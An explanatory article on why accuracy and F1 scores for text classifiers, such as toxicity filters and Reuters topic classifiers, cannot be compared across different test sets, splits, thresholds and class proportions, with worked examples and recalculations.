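# Comparing text classifiers whose accuracy and F1 scores come from different test sets

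## What a reported accuracy or F1 score measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters do this with emails, and toxicity classifiers do it with forum messages. Developers test a classifier on texts that people have already labelled and count how often its labels match the human ones. They usually report the result as accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly, or F1, a score that focuses on one class of interest, such as toxic messages. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for two-class classifiers at two of them. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing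 competitions, and found that one version of F1 was the most common measure.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that a score depends not only on the classifier but also on the test set, the decision threshold, the averaging rule and the software that computed it. Two equally good classifiers can therefore have quite different published scores, and a good classifier can have the same score as a poor one. Readers nonetheless tend to take accuracy and F1 scores as properties of the classifier.

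Developers usually divide their labelled texts into three parts. They fit the classifier on the training set, then use the validation set, or development set, to choose between versions of the classifier and tune its settings. They measure the finished classifier on the test set, or held-out set, whose texts played no part in building it. The EU's AI Act has similar legal definitions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market or into service.

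### From counts to scores

Take two invented classifiers, A and B, that label messages as toxic or not toxic. Toxic is the positive class, the one that the classifiers exist to find. The developers of A tested it on 1,000 messages, 100 of them toxic. A caught 70 of the toxic messages and missed 30. It also flagged 27 of the 900 harmless messages by mistake and correctly passed the other 873. A table that sorts the items in this way, by true class and predicted class, is a confusion matrix:

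| Classifier A | Truly toxic | Truly not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 70 true positives (TP) | 27 false positives (FP) |
| Labelled not toxic | 30 false negatives (FN) | 873 true negatives (TN) |

"Truly" here means "according to the human annotators". B's test set was smaller, with 200 messages, of which 100 were again toxic. B caught 80 of the toxic messages and missed 20 (TP 80, FN 20). It flagged 10 of the 100 harmless messages and passed the other 90 (FP 10, TN 90).

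All the usual scores are calculated from these four counts. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive items that it labels positive, and the true negative rate is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. Precision is the share of items labelled positive that really are positive. According to Berrar's *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (2024), medical papers call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value" and the true negative rate "specificity".

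F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of precision is (TP + FP) / TP and that of recall is (TP + FN) / TP. Their average is (2TP + FP + FN) / (2TP), and inverting this gives the formula in the table below. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller value than a plain average is. For example, a classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the plain average is 0.55.

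Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of recall over the classes, so with two classes it is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Opitz interprets it as an estimate of the chance that the classifier correctly labels an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.943 | 0.850 |
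| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| True negative rate | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.722 | 0.889 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + true negative rate) / 2 | 0.835 | 0.850 |

Accuracy favours A, by 0.093. F1 favours B, by 0.131.

### What each score leaves out

Every classifier run on A's test set gets the same 100 toxic and 900 harmless messages, so the number of each it classifies correctly determines the whole confusion matrix. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes this as two degrees of freedom, which any single score reduces to one. Some different matrices must therefore have the same score. A's accuracy of 0.943 reflects 57 errors, but it doesn't show how many were missed toxic messages and how many were false alarms. A classifier that missed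 57 toxic messages and raised no false alarms would also have an accuracy of 0.943, with a recall of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.601.

Accuracy treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, which Flores and colleagues consider wrong for many uses. In criminal sentencing, it would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. On a forum, missing a threat would count the same as hiding a harmless joke.

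F1 does not count true negatives. Baygin and colleagues show the effect by adding true negatives to a matrix of 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. As the true negatives increase from 0 to 10,000, accuracy rises from 0.818 to 0.998 and F1 stays at 0.900. Whether this is a defect depends on the task. In document search, where F1 originated, it is an advantage. Hand and colleagues see no reason why a vast number of correctly ignored documents should raise the score, but they object to people using F1 for other tasks out of habit. They also note that F1, unlike accuracy, precision or recall, is not the probability of any event, so an F1 of 0.711 is harder to explain in words.

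F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, F1 is 0.727 when the rarer class is positive and 0.984 when the other class is, although the predictions are identical and accuracy is 0.970 in both cases. An F1 score for "toxicity detection" normally treats toxic as the positive class, but the paper needs to state it.

### The threshold behind the labels

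Most classifiers compute a score for each text, such as an estimated probability that it is toxic, and assign the positive label if the score is above a threshold. Hand and colleagues therefore count the threshold as part of the classifier, alongside the function that computes the scores.

Berrar's worked example has ten items, five positive and five negative, with classifier scores from 0.10 to 0.95. With the threshold between 0.50 and 0.60, the classifier labels four items positive, three of them correctly, so accuracy is 0.70 and F1 is 0.67. Lowering the threshold just enough to include the next item, which has a score of 0.50 and is truly positive, raises both accuracy and F1 to 0.80, although the classifier's scores for the items have not changed.

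The effect can still be considerable on larger sets. Baygin and colleagues applied five thresholds to one set of simulated scores for 2,000 test items, a tenth of which were positive. They chose four of the thresholds on a separate validation set, using different rules, and the fifth was the default of 0.5.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.353 | 0.515 |
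| 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.435 | 0.591 |
| 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.503 | 0.643 |
| 0.500 (default) | 0.820 | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.738 |

The lowest threshold came from a rule that required a recall of at least 0.95 on the validation set, and the highest from a search for the best F1. The F1 scores at these two thresholds differ by 0.223, even though the classifier scores and test items are the same. This difference is larger than the gap between A and B. The data are artificial, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but the mechanism is general. A developer who wants few missed positives will accept a lower F1 than one who tunes for F1, and a reader cannot tell from the published score alone which goal the developer had.

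### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose that 1% of messages are toxic. A classifier that labels every message as not toxic has an accuracy of 0.990, even though it detects none of the toxic ones.

Baygin and colleagues set this rule against a model that does some work. Their test set has 10,000 items, 100 of them positive. The model finds 80 of the positives at the price of 495 false alarms, for an accuracy of 0.949. By accuracy, then, the useless rule wins. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.500 for the rule and 0.875 for the model, and so does F1, with 0 and 0.237. (The precision of the rule is zero divided by zero, since it labels nothing positive. Depending on one setting, the widely used Python library scikit-learn reports this as 0, as 1 or as undefined.)

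The always-negative rule provides a baseline for accuracy, scoring 0.900 on A's test set and 0.500 on B's. A's accuracy of 0.943 is only 0.043 above its baseline, whereas B's 0.850 is 0.350 above. The rule makes 100 errors on each test set, while A makes 57 and B makes 30. A's lead in accuracy looks much less impressive against these baselines, but they don't show that B is the better classifier, because the two test sets have different class proportions.

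### A score is an estimate

A score from a test set is an estimate of how the classifier would do on the wider population of texts. The 200 messages in B's test set represent the messages that B would classify in use, and another 200 from the same source would have given somewhat different counts.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The report is about tests of large language models, but the distinction applies to any classifier. A's score of 943 correct out of 1,000 messages is its benchmark accuracy. The claim that A detects toxic messages better than B is about generalized accuracy, so it needs more evidence, including an interval around each score.

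Generalizing from the sample to the population also requires assumptions. Berrar explains that the standard interval formulas assume that the test items are a random sample from the target population and that predictions for different items are independent. Either assumption can fail in practice. For example, messages collected by searching for swear words are not a random sample of a forum, and fifty replies from one quarrel are not independent items.

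Even on a shared test set, the worse classifier may get the better score. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, write M(A, x) for the score of classifier A on test set x. They argue that if A's F1 on x is 0.04 higher than B's, we still cannot be certain that A is better, since A may have scored higher on this particular x by accident. Published comparisons are often weaker because they use M(A, x) and M(B, y), the scores of two classifiers on two different test sets. Subtracting one score from the other mixes the difference between the classifiers with the difference between the test sets.

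### Why A and B may change places

Two measures can rank a pair of classifiers differently on the same test set. Opitz recomputed the results of a 2017 SemEval contest in which 37 systems sorted the same tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked the systems by balanced accuracy, and two of them shared first place with 0.681. Their plain accuracies were 0.651 and 0.658. The fifth-place system had a plain accuracy of 0.664, the highest among the top eight. Hand and colleagues ran four standard classifiers on two public data sets and found that the ranking could change radically depending on which of ten measures they used.

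So part of the disagreement over A and B may come simply from what accuracy and F1 count. The rest has several possible sources, more than one of which may be at work:

- The messages may come from different places, or the annotators may have had different ideas of what is toxic.
- One message in ten is toxic in A's test set and one in two in B's. Accuracy and F1 both respond to these proportions, even when recall and the true negative rate stay the same.
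- The F1 scores might follow different rules. Here the counts show that both are for the toxic class, but a paper that prints only "F1" could equally mean an average over both classes.
- A's developers may have set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and B's a low one to catch more toxic messages.
- Chance plays a part, and more so for B, where a single message moves accuracy by 0.005.
- Copies of test messages may have found their way into the training data of one classifier, or its developers may have tuned it on the test set, and its score is then too high.
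- One of the two classifiers may actually be better at recognising toxic messages.

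## Check whether the two scores come from the same data

The developers of A and B each collected and labelled their own messages, so this pair fails the first check straight away. Many published comparisons look sounder, because both papers name the same well-known collection. The scores may still not be comparable, since the papers may have used different releases of it, counted different classes or tested on different documents. It is best to check in this order:

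1. Collection and version: do both papers use the same release, with the same corrections to the labels?
2. Label set: do both count the same classes, including any class for "none of these"?
3. Removed items: did either team drop documents, such as duplicates, unlabelled texts or texts from rare classes?
4. Split: are the test items the same ones?
5. Metric: do both papers calculate the same score in the same way?
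6. Training data and tuning: did both classifiers learn from similar data, and did both teams put similar effort into the settings?

If any of the first four checks fails, the scores come from different tests. A reader who has the counts can fix a mismatch in the metric by recalculating the score. The last check matters only for some purposes. A forum buying a finished toxicity classifier need not care how much training data each candidate had, but a researcher who claims that a new method is better than an old one does, because extra data or more careful tuning could produce the same gain.

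### The versions of the Reuters collection

Reuters-21578 shows how the early checks fail. According to Stanford NLP's online textbook page *Evaluation of text classification*, the dataset was historically the main benchmark for text classification. It contains 21,578 Reuters newswire stories from 1987. Staff at Reuters and the company Carnegie Group assigned the stories to economic topics such as "gold" and "money-supply". A story can have several topics or none, so researchers usually build a separate two-class classifier for each topic and combine the results.

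The first public release of the Reuters collection, in January 1993, had 22,173 stories. Its formatting was ambiguous, so researchers who wanted to leave out stories without topics identified them in different ways and ended up with different training and test sets. In 1996 a group of them discussed how to make their results more comparable. Steve Finch and David Lewis then cleaned up the collection, removing 595 exact duplicates and correcting many errors in the labels. In his README for the new release, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *IR System for Reuters DB*, Lewis warns that results on the new splits cannot be compared with any published results on the old release. Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004) also corrected the category assignments in RCV1, a later and much larger Reuters collection, and called the corrected version RCV1-v2.

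Unlabelled stories caused more trouble than duplicates. Some stories have no topic because none applies, but others apparently have none because nobody indexed them. Lewis describes many stories that clearly belong to a topic but lack its label, with large numbers in certain periods. In a test set, an unlabelled story counts as a negative example for every topic. If a classifier correctly assigns the gold topic to an unlabelled story about gold, the result is scored as a false positive.

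By 1999, researchers had published results on five versions of the collection. Controlled runs of three classifiers showed that the large share of unlabelled stories in some versions significantly affected the scores. Results on those versions were hard to interpret and had caused considerable confusion in the literature.

A would show the same effect if its developers had added 100 unlabelled messages and counted them all as harmless, although 20 were toxic. At its usual rates, A would flag 14 of the 20 toxic messages and 2 of the other 80. All 16 flagged messages would count as false positives, and A's F1 would fall from 0.711 to 0.657.

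To remove the ambiguity, Lewis specified exactly which stories belong to each of three standard splits:

| Split | Training | Test | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModLewis | 13,625 | 6,188 | 1,765 |
| ModApte | 9,603 | 3,299 | 8,676 |
| ModHayes | 20,856 | 722 | 0 |

ModLewis and ModApte both put stories dated up to 7 April 1987 in the training set and later ones in the test set. But ModApte leaves out stories that had no topic in the original data, which removes 2,889 stories from the test set. Two papers could therefore both report results on "Reuters-21578, split by date" even though one test set is nearly twice as large as the other. In practice, nearly all later work uses ModApte.

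### Ten, 90 or 115 categories

Researchers who agreed on ModApte still had to choose which topics to count. The collection defines 135 topics, but 20 have no training story under this split, which leaves 115 that a classifier can learn. Only 90 of these have at least one test story, and some researchers use just the ten topics with the most training stories. The documents are the same 12,902 in all three cases, so two papers can use the same version and split but different label sets.

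Researchers who preferred ten topics argued that machine learning cannot work well with very few examples, and that scores based on a handful of test stories vary too much to interpret. Others replied that the field would advance only if researchers also worked on rare topics.

Debole and Sebastiani measured how much the choice of subset affects scores in *An Analysis of the Relative Hardness of Reuters-21578 Subsets* (2005). They ran three standard learning methods (Rocchio, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines) on all three subsets, varying how they selected and weighted words. Each figure below is an average over 48 experiments. Micro F1 pools the counts from all topics before calculating the score, while macro F1 gives every topic equal weight.

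| Topics counted | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.724 |
| 90 | 0.787 | 0.527 |
| 115 | 0.784 | 0.578 |

Going from the ten largest topics to all 90 lowers macro F1 much more than micro F1. The 80 added topics are harder because they have only about 30 training stories each on average, compared with 719 for the ten largest. Macro F1 weights every topic equally, so it depends mostly on the 80 harder topics. Micro F1 still depends mostly on the ten largest, which account for 2,787 of the 3,744 positive test examples.

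In the last row, macro F1 goes up even though the 25 added topics have only 2.5 training stories each on average. This happens because these topics have no test stories at all. A classifier therefore cannot have true positives or false negatives on them, and the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) reduces to 0 / FP. A single false positive makes F1 zero. If there are no false positives, F1 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and Debole and Sebastiani counted it as 1 because every decision was correct. They explain that with so few examples, tuning tends to set a high threshold for these topics, so the classifier often flags nothing and gets a perfect score.

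The size of this effect can be calculated from the table if macro F1 is the plain average of the topic scores. For the average over 115 topics to reach 0.578, the 25 added topics must average about 0.76, which is higher than the 0.724 for the ten topics with the most training data. If the researchers had counted an undefined F1 as 0 instead, macro F1 on 115 topics would have been about 0.41. Micro F1 hardly changes because the added topics add only a few false positives to the pooled counts.

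A classifier with a macro F1 of 0.58 on 115 topics may be no better than one with 0.53 on 90. Debole and Sebastiani offer their averages as an indirect way to compare results across subsets. But an average may not fit a particular classifier. Rocchio's macro F1, for example, was lower on 115 topics than on 90, against the general trend.

### One split in several sizes

Even the name of a split does not guarantee that the documents are the same. Lewis asked researchers not to screen out any of the 3,299 ModApte test stories, because doing so would make their results incomparable with other studies. Several public copies of the data are nevertheless smaller:

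- Williams, in *The Reuters-21578 benchmark corpus, ApteMod version*, describes a widely used copy with 7,769 training and 3,019 test stories. It keeps only the 90 topics that have both training and test stories, and every story in it has at least one of them.
- UTIA's *Reuters-21578 text categorization collection* uses the name ModApte for a copy with 3,018 test stories, after the removal of topics that contained only one document.
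- Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "reuters21578"* gives two sizes for ModApte on one page. The metadata list 9,603 training and 3,299 test stories, and a table further down lists 8,762 and 3,009.

Some of this is probably accidental. Getting the exact number of documents for each category usually takes a lot of time, according to the University of Trento's *TEXT CATEGORIZATION Corpora* page, which offers the split in a ready-made format for that reason.

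The copy with 3,019 test stories lacks 280 of the original 3,299. Since every remaining story has at least one of the 90 topics, the missing ones presumably have none. A classifier can only make false positives on such stories, so leaving them out can raise micro F1 but never lower it. The gain is likely to be small. For example, if a hypothetical classifier has a precision and recall of 0.80 on the 3,744 positive examples and would make a false positive on one in five of the missing stories, including them would lower its micro F1 from 0.800 to 0.794. A difference of 0.006 is negligible when two scores are 0.10 apart, but papers often claim improvements of less than 0.01. Comparing the number of test documents in the two papers takes a few seconds and catches most of these mismatches.

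### F1 against break-even scores

Some researchers who worked on Reuters reported a break-even score instead of F1. They moved the threshold until precision and recall were equal and reported the common value. Stanford NLP sets results of both kinds side by side, all for ModApte and all averaged in the micro way:

| Score | Naive Bayes | Rocchio | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, 90 topics | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
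| Break-even, 118 topics | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Rocchio beats naive Bayes by 0.05 in the first row but trails it by 0.13 in the second. Stanford NLP partly attributes the differences to the metric and the number of topics. These two factors cannot fully explain them, because the support vector machine's score falls by only 0.02 between the rows while Rocchio's falls by 0.23. The rows come from different research groups, which may well have implemented Rocchio differently. Since the metric, the number of topics and the research group all change between the rows, nobody can tell from the table how much each contributed.

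### How often current papers fail the checks

Reuters-21578 is old, but the problems are not. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, compare published classifiers in a review whose current version covers methods up to May 2026. They took most of the scores from other papers and accepted a score only if the split and metric matched. They also looked for changes to the data, such as missing classes or removed samples. Counting the papers that they cite for each reason for exclusion gives a rough idea of which checks fail most often:

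| Reason for exclusion | Papers cited |
|---|---|
| Used only other collections | 35 |
| Used a different split | 10 |
| Used fewer training examples | 8 |
| Changed the number of classes | 3 |
| Did not report the split | 3 |
| Used different measures | 2 |
| Sampled their own split instead of using the standard one | 1 |
| Added training data from external sources | 1 |

A few papers appear in two rows. The list is also not a random sample of the literature, so the proportions are only indicative. Scherp and colleagues add that the reasons for such changes were not always clear from the papers.

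The checks apply to each score separately, because some papers passed on one collection and failed on another. For MR, a set of movie-review sentences, the review leaves out the scores of three classifiers because their developers used a different variant or split, but it keeps the same classifiers' scores on other collections.

The review includes three versions of the Reuters data, none of them the full ModApte split. R8 and R52 are subsets with eight and 52 classes and one label per story. The third version has 90 classes, several labels per story and the same 3,019 test stories as the ApteMod copy. BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples, has an accuracy of 98.0% on R8 and 96.2% on R52. Its score of 92.2% on the 90-class version is instead an F1 calculated for each document and then averaged over documents. The sentence "BERT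 reaches 98% on Reuters" could therefore be true, but it doesn't specify the version of the data or the metric.

### When a paper does not describe its split

An incomplete description of the data split is harder to deal with than a visible mismatch. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, built a classifier for habits of thought such as overgeneralisation and "mind reading", and wanted to compare it with two earlier papers that had used the same data set of 2,530 texts. Both earlier teams reported splitting the data 80/20 into training and test sets. One did not mention a validation set. The other mentioned both validation and test sets, but did not specify whether the validation texts came from the 80% or whether the 20% served both purposes. Neither team had published code that could clarify this.

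Kolonin and Arinicheva responded by holding back 20% of the texts as a test set and dividing the rest into training and validation sets. They report a macro F1 of 0.38 for their main classifier with this separation, and 0.44 when the same texts were used for validation and testing. That difference of 0.06 is as large as their lead over the better earlier result, which they put at 0.32. If the earlier team tuned on its test set, its score is too high and the real lead is larger than 0.06. Otherwise, the comparison is fair on this point, though the test texts probably still differ.

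The 0.32 is Kolonin and Arinicheva's recalculation of the earlier paper's overall F1, which that paper reports as 0.45. They worked from the scores for the individual classes and left out the "No Distortion" class because their own score does not include it. They could not fully explain the discrepancy, but suspect that the earlier team used a weighted average. The recalculated figure is the better match for their own score, and their classifier beats it. A reader who compared only the headline numbers would have concluded that their classifier was worse.

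### Training data and tuning

Classifiers tested on the same data may have learned from very different amounts of data. In the review by Scherp and colleagues, the language model GPT-3.5 has an accuracy of 91.6% on R52 after seeing 16 examples per class in its instructions, while BERT has 96.2% after training on all 6,532 training stories. Comparing these scores shows which set-up labels the stories better, but not which model would be better with equal amounts of data.

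Some methods even use the test documents, without their labels, during training. The original TextGCN, for example, builds a network of words and documents that includes the test set. Scherp and colleagues point out that such methods score notably lower when adapted to work without the test documents. They therefore compare only scores obtained without using those documents in training.

Tuning is the hardest part to check from a paper. While collecting scores, Scherp and colleagues noticed that results for the same BERT model on the same data and split differed between papers. They gathered these results and added their own runs, changing only the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model). The table shows the standard-sized model's accuracy in per cent on three collections: newsgroup posts in 20 classes (20ng), medical abstracts in 23 classes (ohsumed) and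 the movie-review sentences (MR).

| Learning rate | Run by | 20ng | ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Scherp and colleagues | 87.21 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Scherp and colleagues | 87.31 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | – | 65.71 | – |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | another team, with special preprocessing | 85.20 | 70.53 | 85.71 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | 84.54 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
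| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | 85.3 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
| not given | another team, with special preprocessing | – | 60.46 | 76.13 |
| not given | another team | – | – | 85.7 |
| not given | another team | 83.1 | – | – |

The widest spread is on ohsumed, from 60.46 to 73.54, or 13 points. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the team with the lowest result chose a poor setting, such as too high a learning rate, but this is a guess, since the team did not state the rate. The team also preprocessed the texts in a special way, so BERT's input differed slightly from that in the other rows. Without this result, the spread is 7.8 points, still larger than most published improvements.

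Some of the spread comes from the learning rate, at least on ohsumed, which has only 3,357 training texts. In the reviewers' own runs, lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ raised accuracy on ohsumed by 2.1 points but changed it by no more than 0.25 points on the other two collections. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gained 2.6 points on ohsumed from an even smaller change in the learning rate.

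The learning rate cannot explain every difference, though. Two teams both used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on ohsumed and got 71.46 and 65.71. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely cause, because the standard deviations over repeated runs were only 0.54 and 0.30. RoBERTa, a related model, shows a similar gap of 4.4 points between two papers that state the same rate. Scherp and colleagues list other possible causes, including preprocessing, the number of texts per training step, software details and tuning effort. Papers often omit some of these, so a reader may be unable to find the cause.

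Two published scores therefore need a shared split to be comparable, but a shared split is not enough. For example, the team with the lowest BERT results used BERT as the baseline for its new method, GLTC. On ohsumed, GLTC had an accuracy of 71.82%, which is 11.4 points above the team's own BERT score but 1.7 points below the best BERT score in the table. On MR, it had an accuracy of 80.29%, which is 4.2 points above the team's own BERT score but 6.6 points below the best one.

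## Allow for different class proportions

Two test sets may contain the same kinds of messages and follow the same labelling rules but differ in class proportions, as A's and B's do (10% and 50% toxic). A reader who knows each classifier's recall and true negative rate can calculate how much this difference changes accuracy and F1, and compare the classifiers at the same prevalence. The calculation assumes that each classifier's two rates would be the same on the other test set, which is not always true.

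### Scores as functions of prevalence

Here π is prevalence, TPR is recall and TNR is the true negative rate. A test set of n messages has nπ toxic ones, and the classifier catches nπ × TPR of them. It also has n(1 − π) harmless ones, and the classifier wrongly flags n(1 − π) × (1 − TNR) of those. Putting these counts into the definitions of the scores gives the following formulas, where n cancels out, so the size of the test set doesn't affect the expected score.

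| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR |
| Precision | π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)) |
| F1 | 2π × TPR / (π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR)) |

Accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, weighted by the class proportions. When toxic messages are rare, accuracy is close to the true negative rate. Precision falls as toxic messages become rarer, because there are fewer of them to catch and more harmless messages to flag by mistake. F1 falls too, because it combines precision with recall, which stays the same.

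B has a recall of 0.80 and a true negative rate of 0.90. On 1,000 messages with A's proportions, it would catch 80 of the 100 toxic messages and flag 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 890 / 1,000 = 0.890, its precision 80 / 170 = 0.471 and its F1 160 / 270 = 0.593. The table shows the results of the same calculation for both classifiers at several prevalences.

| Toxic share | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
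|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.967 | 0.899 | 0.191 | 0.075 | 0.300 | 0.137 |
| 10% | 0.943 | 0.890 | 0.722 | 0.471 | 0.711 | 0.593 |
| 20% | 0.916 | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0.727 |
| 35% | 0.876 | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.812 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.959 | 0.889 | 0.809 | 0.842 |

In the published scores, A led on accuracy and B led on F1. A leads on both measures when 10% of texts are positive, as in A's test set, and B leads on both when 50% are. B's published F1 lead of 0.131 therefore came from its test set, because B trails by 0.118 at A's proportions. B's accuracy would also fall below the 0.900 that the always-negative rule achieves there.

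### Where the order changes

B's recall on toxic messages is 0.10 higher than A's, but its true negative rate on harmless messages is 0.07 lower. The two classifiers have equal accuracy when there are 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.43 harmless messages for each toxic one, a toxic prevalence of about 41%. At lower prevalences, A has the higher accuracy.

The crossing point for F1 is easier to find with reciprocals, because 2 / F1 = 1 / recall + 1 / precision. The term 1 / precision equals 1 + r × FPR / recall, where r is the number of harmless messages per toxic one and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − TNR. FPR / recall is 0.03 / 0.70 = 0.043 for A and 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 for B. The two F1 scores are equal when r is 2.17, which is a prevalence of about 32%. Between 32% and 41% prevalence, A has higher accuracy but B has higher F1 on the same mix of messages.

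A has higher precision than B at any prevalence, because its ratio of false positives to true positives is always lower. For example, when *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of language models that check papers for invented references, varied the share of invented references from 1% to 5%, the order of the models by precision stayed essentially the same. But precision was low. At 2%, the best independent model had a precision of only about 0.16.

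Real moderation models can change rank just as A and B do. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 40.3% of the harmless items and missed 10.2% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. Mistral-7B had the higher accuracy, 0.745 against 0.678. With the same error rates but only 10% harmful items, OLMo-2-7B would have the higher accuracy, 0.858 against 0.627, and the higher F1 for the harmful class, 0.392 against 0.325. Both accuracies would still be below the 0.900 of a rule that flags nothing. The models change rank when about 41% of items are harmful for accuracy, and about 18% for F1.

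### F1 needs a baseline too

A rule that flags every message has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). This baseline is 0.182 at 10% prevalence and 0.667 at 50%. A's published F1 of 0.711 is 0.529 above the baseline for its test set, while B's 0.842 is 0.175 above its own.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8% of the harmless items in Hu's benchmark and missed 7.7% of the harmful ones. On a balanced set, these rates give an F1 of 0.666 for the harmful class, about the same as flagging everything.

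F1 can even rise while a classifier gets worse. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Laya, a model that takes instructions in ordinary language but returns a choice or a probability instead of text. The task was to identify offensive social media posts in the HateXplain dataset. When Laya was also given five similar posts with their correct labels for each new post, its F1 rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%. Laya flagged far more posts with the examples, which F1 penalises only lightly on a dataset like this one, where offensive posts are common.

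### Measures that move and measures that stay fixed

Recall and the true negative rate each use examples from only one class, so changing the class proportions alone doesn't affect them. Balanced accuracy is their average, so it also stays the same.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and the predicted labels. It equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) divided by the square root of (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN). It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. Unlike F1, it counts true negatives and stays the same if the two classes swap roles. When Baygin and colleagues added 10,000 true negatives to a confusion matrix, its F1 stayed at 0.900, but its MCC rose from −0.100 to 0.899.

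Cohen's kappa measures how much the classifier agrees with the annotators beyond chance. It is (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the agreement expected if the classifier assigned its labels at random but in the same proportions. On a balanced set, B has a c of 0.500 and a kappa of 0.700. At 10% prevalence, B's accuracy is higher, but c rises to 0.764 because most messages are harmless and B labels most of them harmless. Kappa therefore falls to 0.534.

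Baygin and colleagues also evaluated a classifier with the same recall and true negative rate as B at six prevalences. The table gives three of them. The last column, calculated for A and B, shows the prevalence below which A has the higher score.

| Measure | B at 50% | B at 10% | B at 0.1% | A leads below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 41% |
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.471 | 0.008 | always |
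| F1 | 0.842 | 0.593 | 0.016 | 32% |
| MCC | 0.704 | 0.559 | 0.074 | 46% |
| Kappa | 0.700 | 0.534 | 0.014 | 38% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | never |

Two further measures use the classifier's scores rather than its labels, so they need no threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve by averaging precision over the steps in which recall increases.

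Unlike ROC-AUC, average precision depends on prevalence. To show this, Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated each negative score 99 times, which lowered the prevalence from 50% to 1%. ROC-AUC was 0.866 both times, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is not necessarily a worse result, because a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence. On the set with 1% positives, 0.354 is far above chance, while 0.884 on the balanced set is less than twice the chance level.

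### The dispute over which measure to use

Measures that don't depend on prevalence make it easier to compare results from different test sets. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, tested this on records of 6,214 people arrested in Florida, 45% of whom reoffended. Li removed people from one group and added copies from the other to produce data sets of the same size with between 8% and 83% reoffenders. Li trained five models on each data set and ranked them, together with random guessing, by many measures. ROC-AUC gave the most stable rankings. For example, the variance of a gradient boosting machine's rank across the data sets was 0.27 under ROC-AUC, 0.59 under MCC and 1.26 under F1.

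Which classifier works better for a forum can depend on what proportion of its messages are toxic. A measure that ranks classifiers the same way at every prevalence cannot show this, so its ranking can be stable but wrong for some forums.

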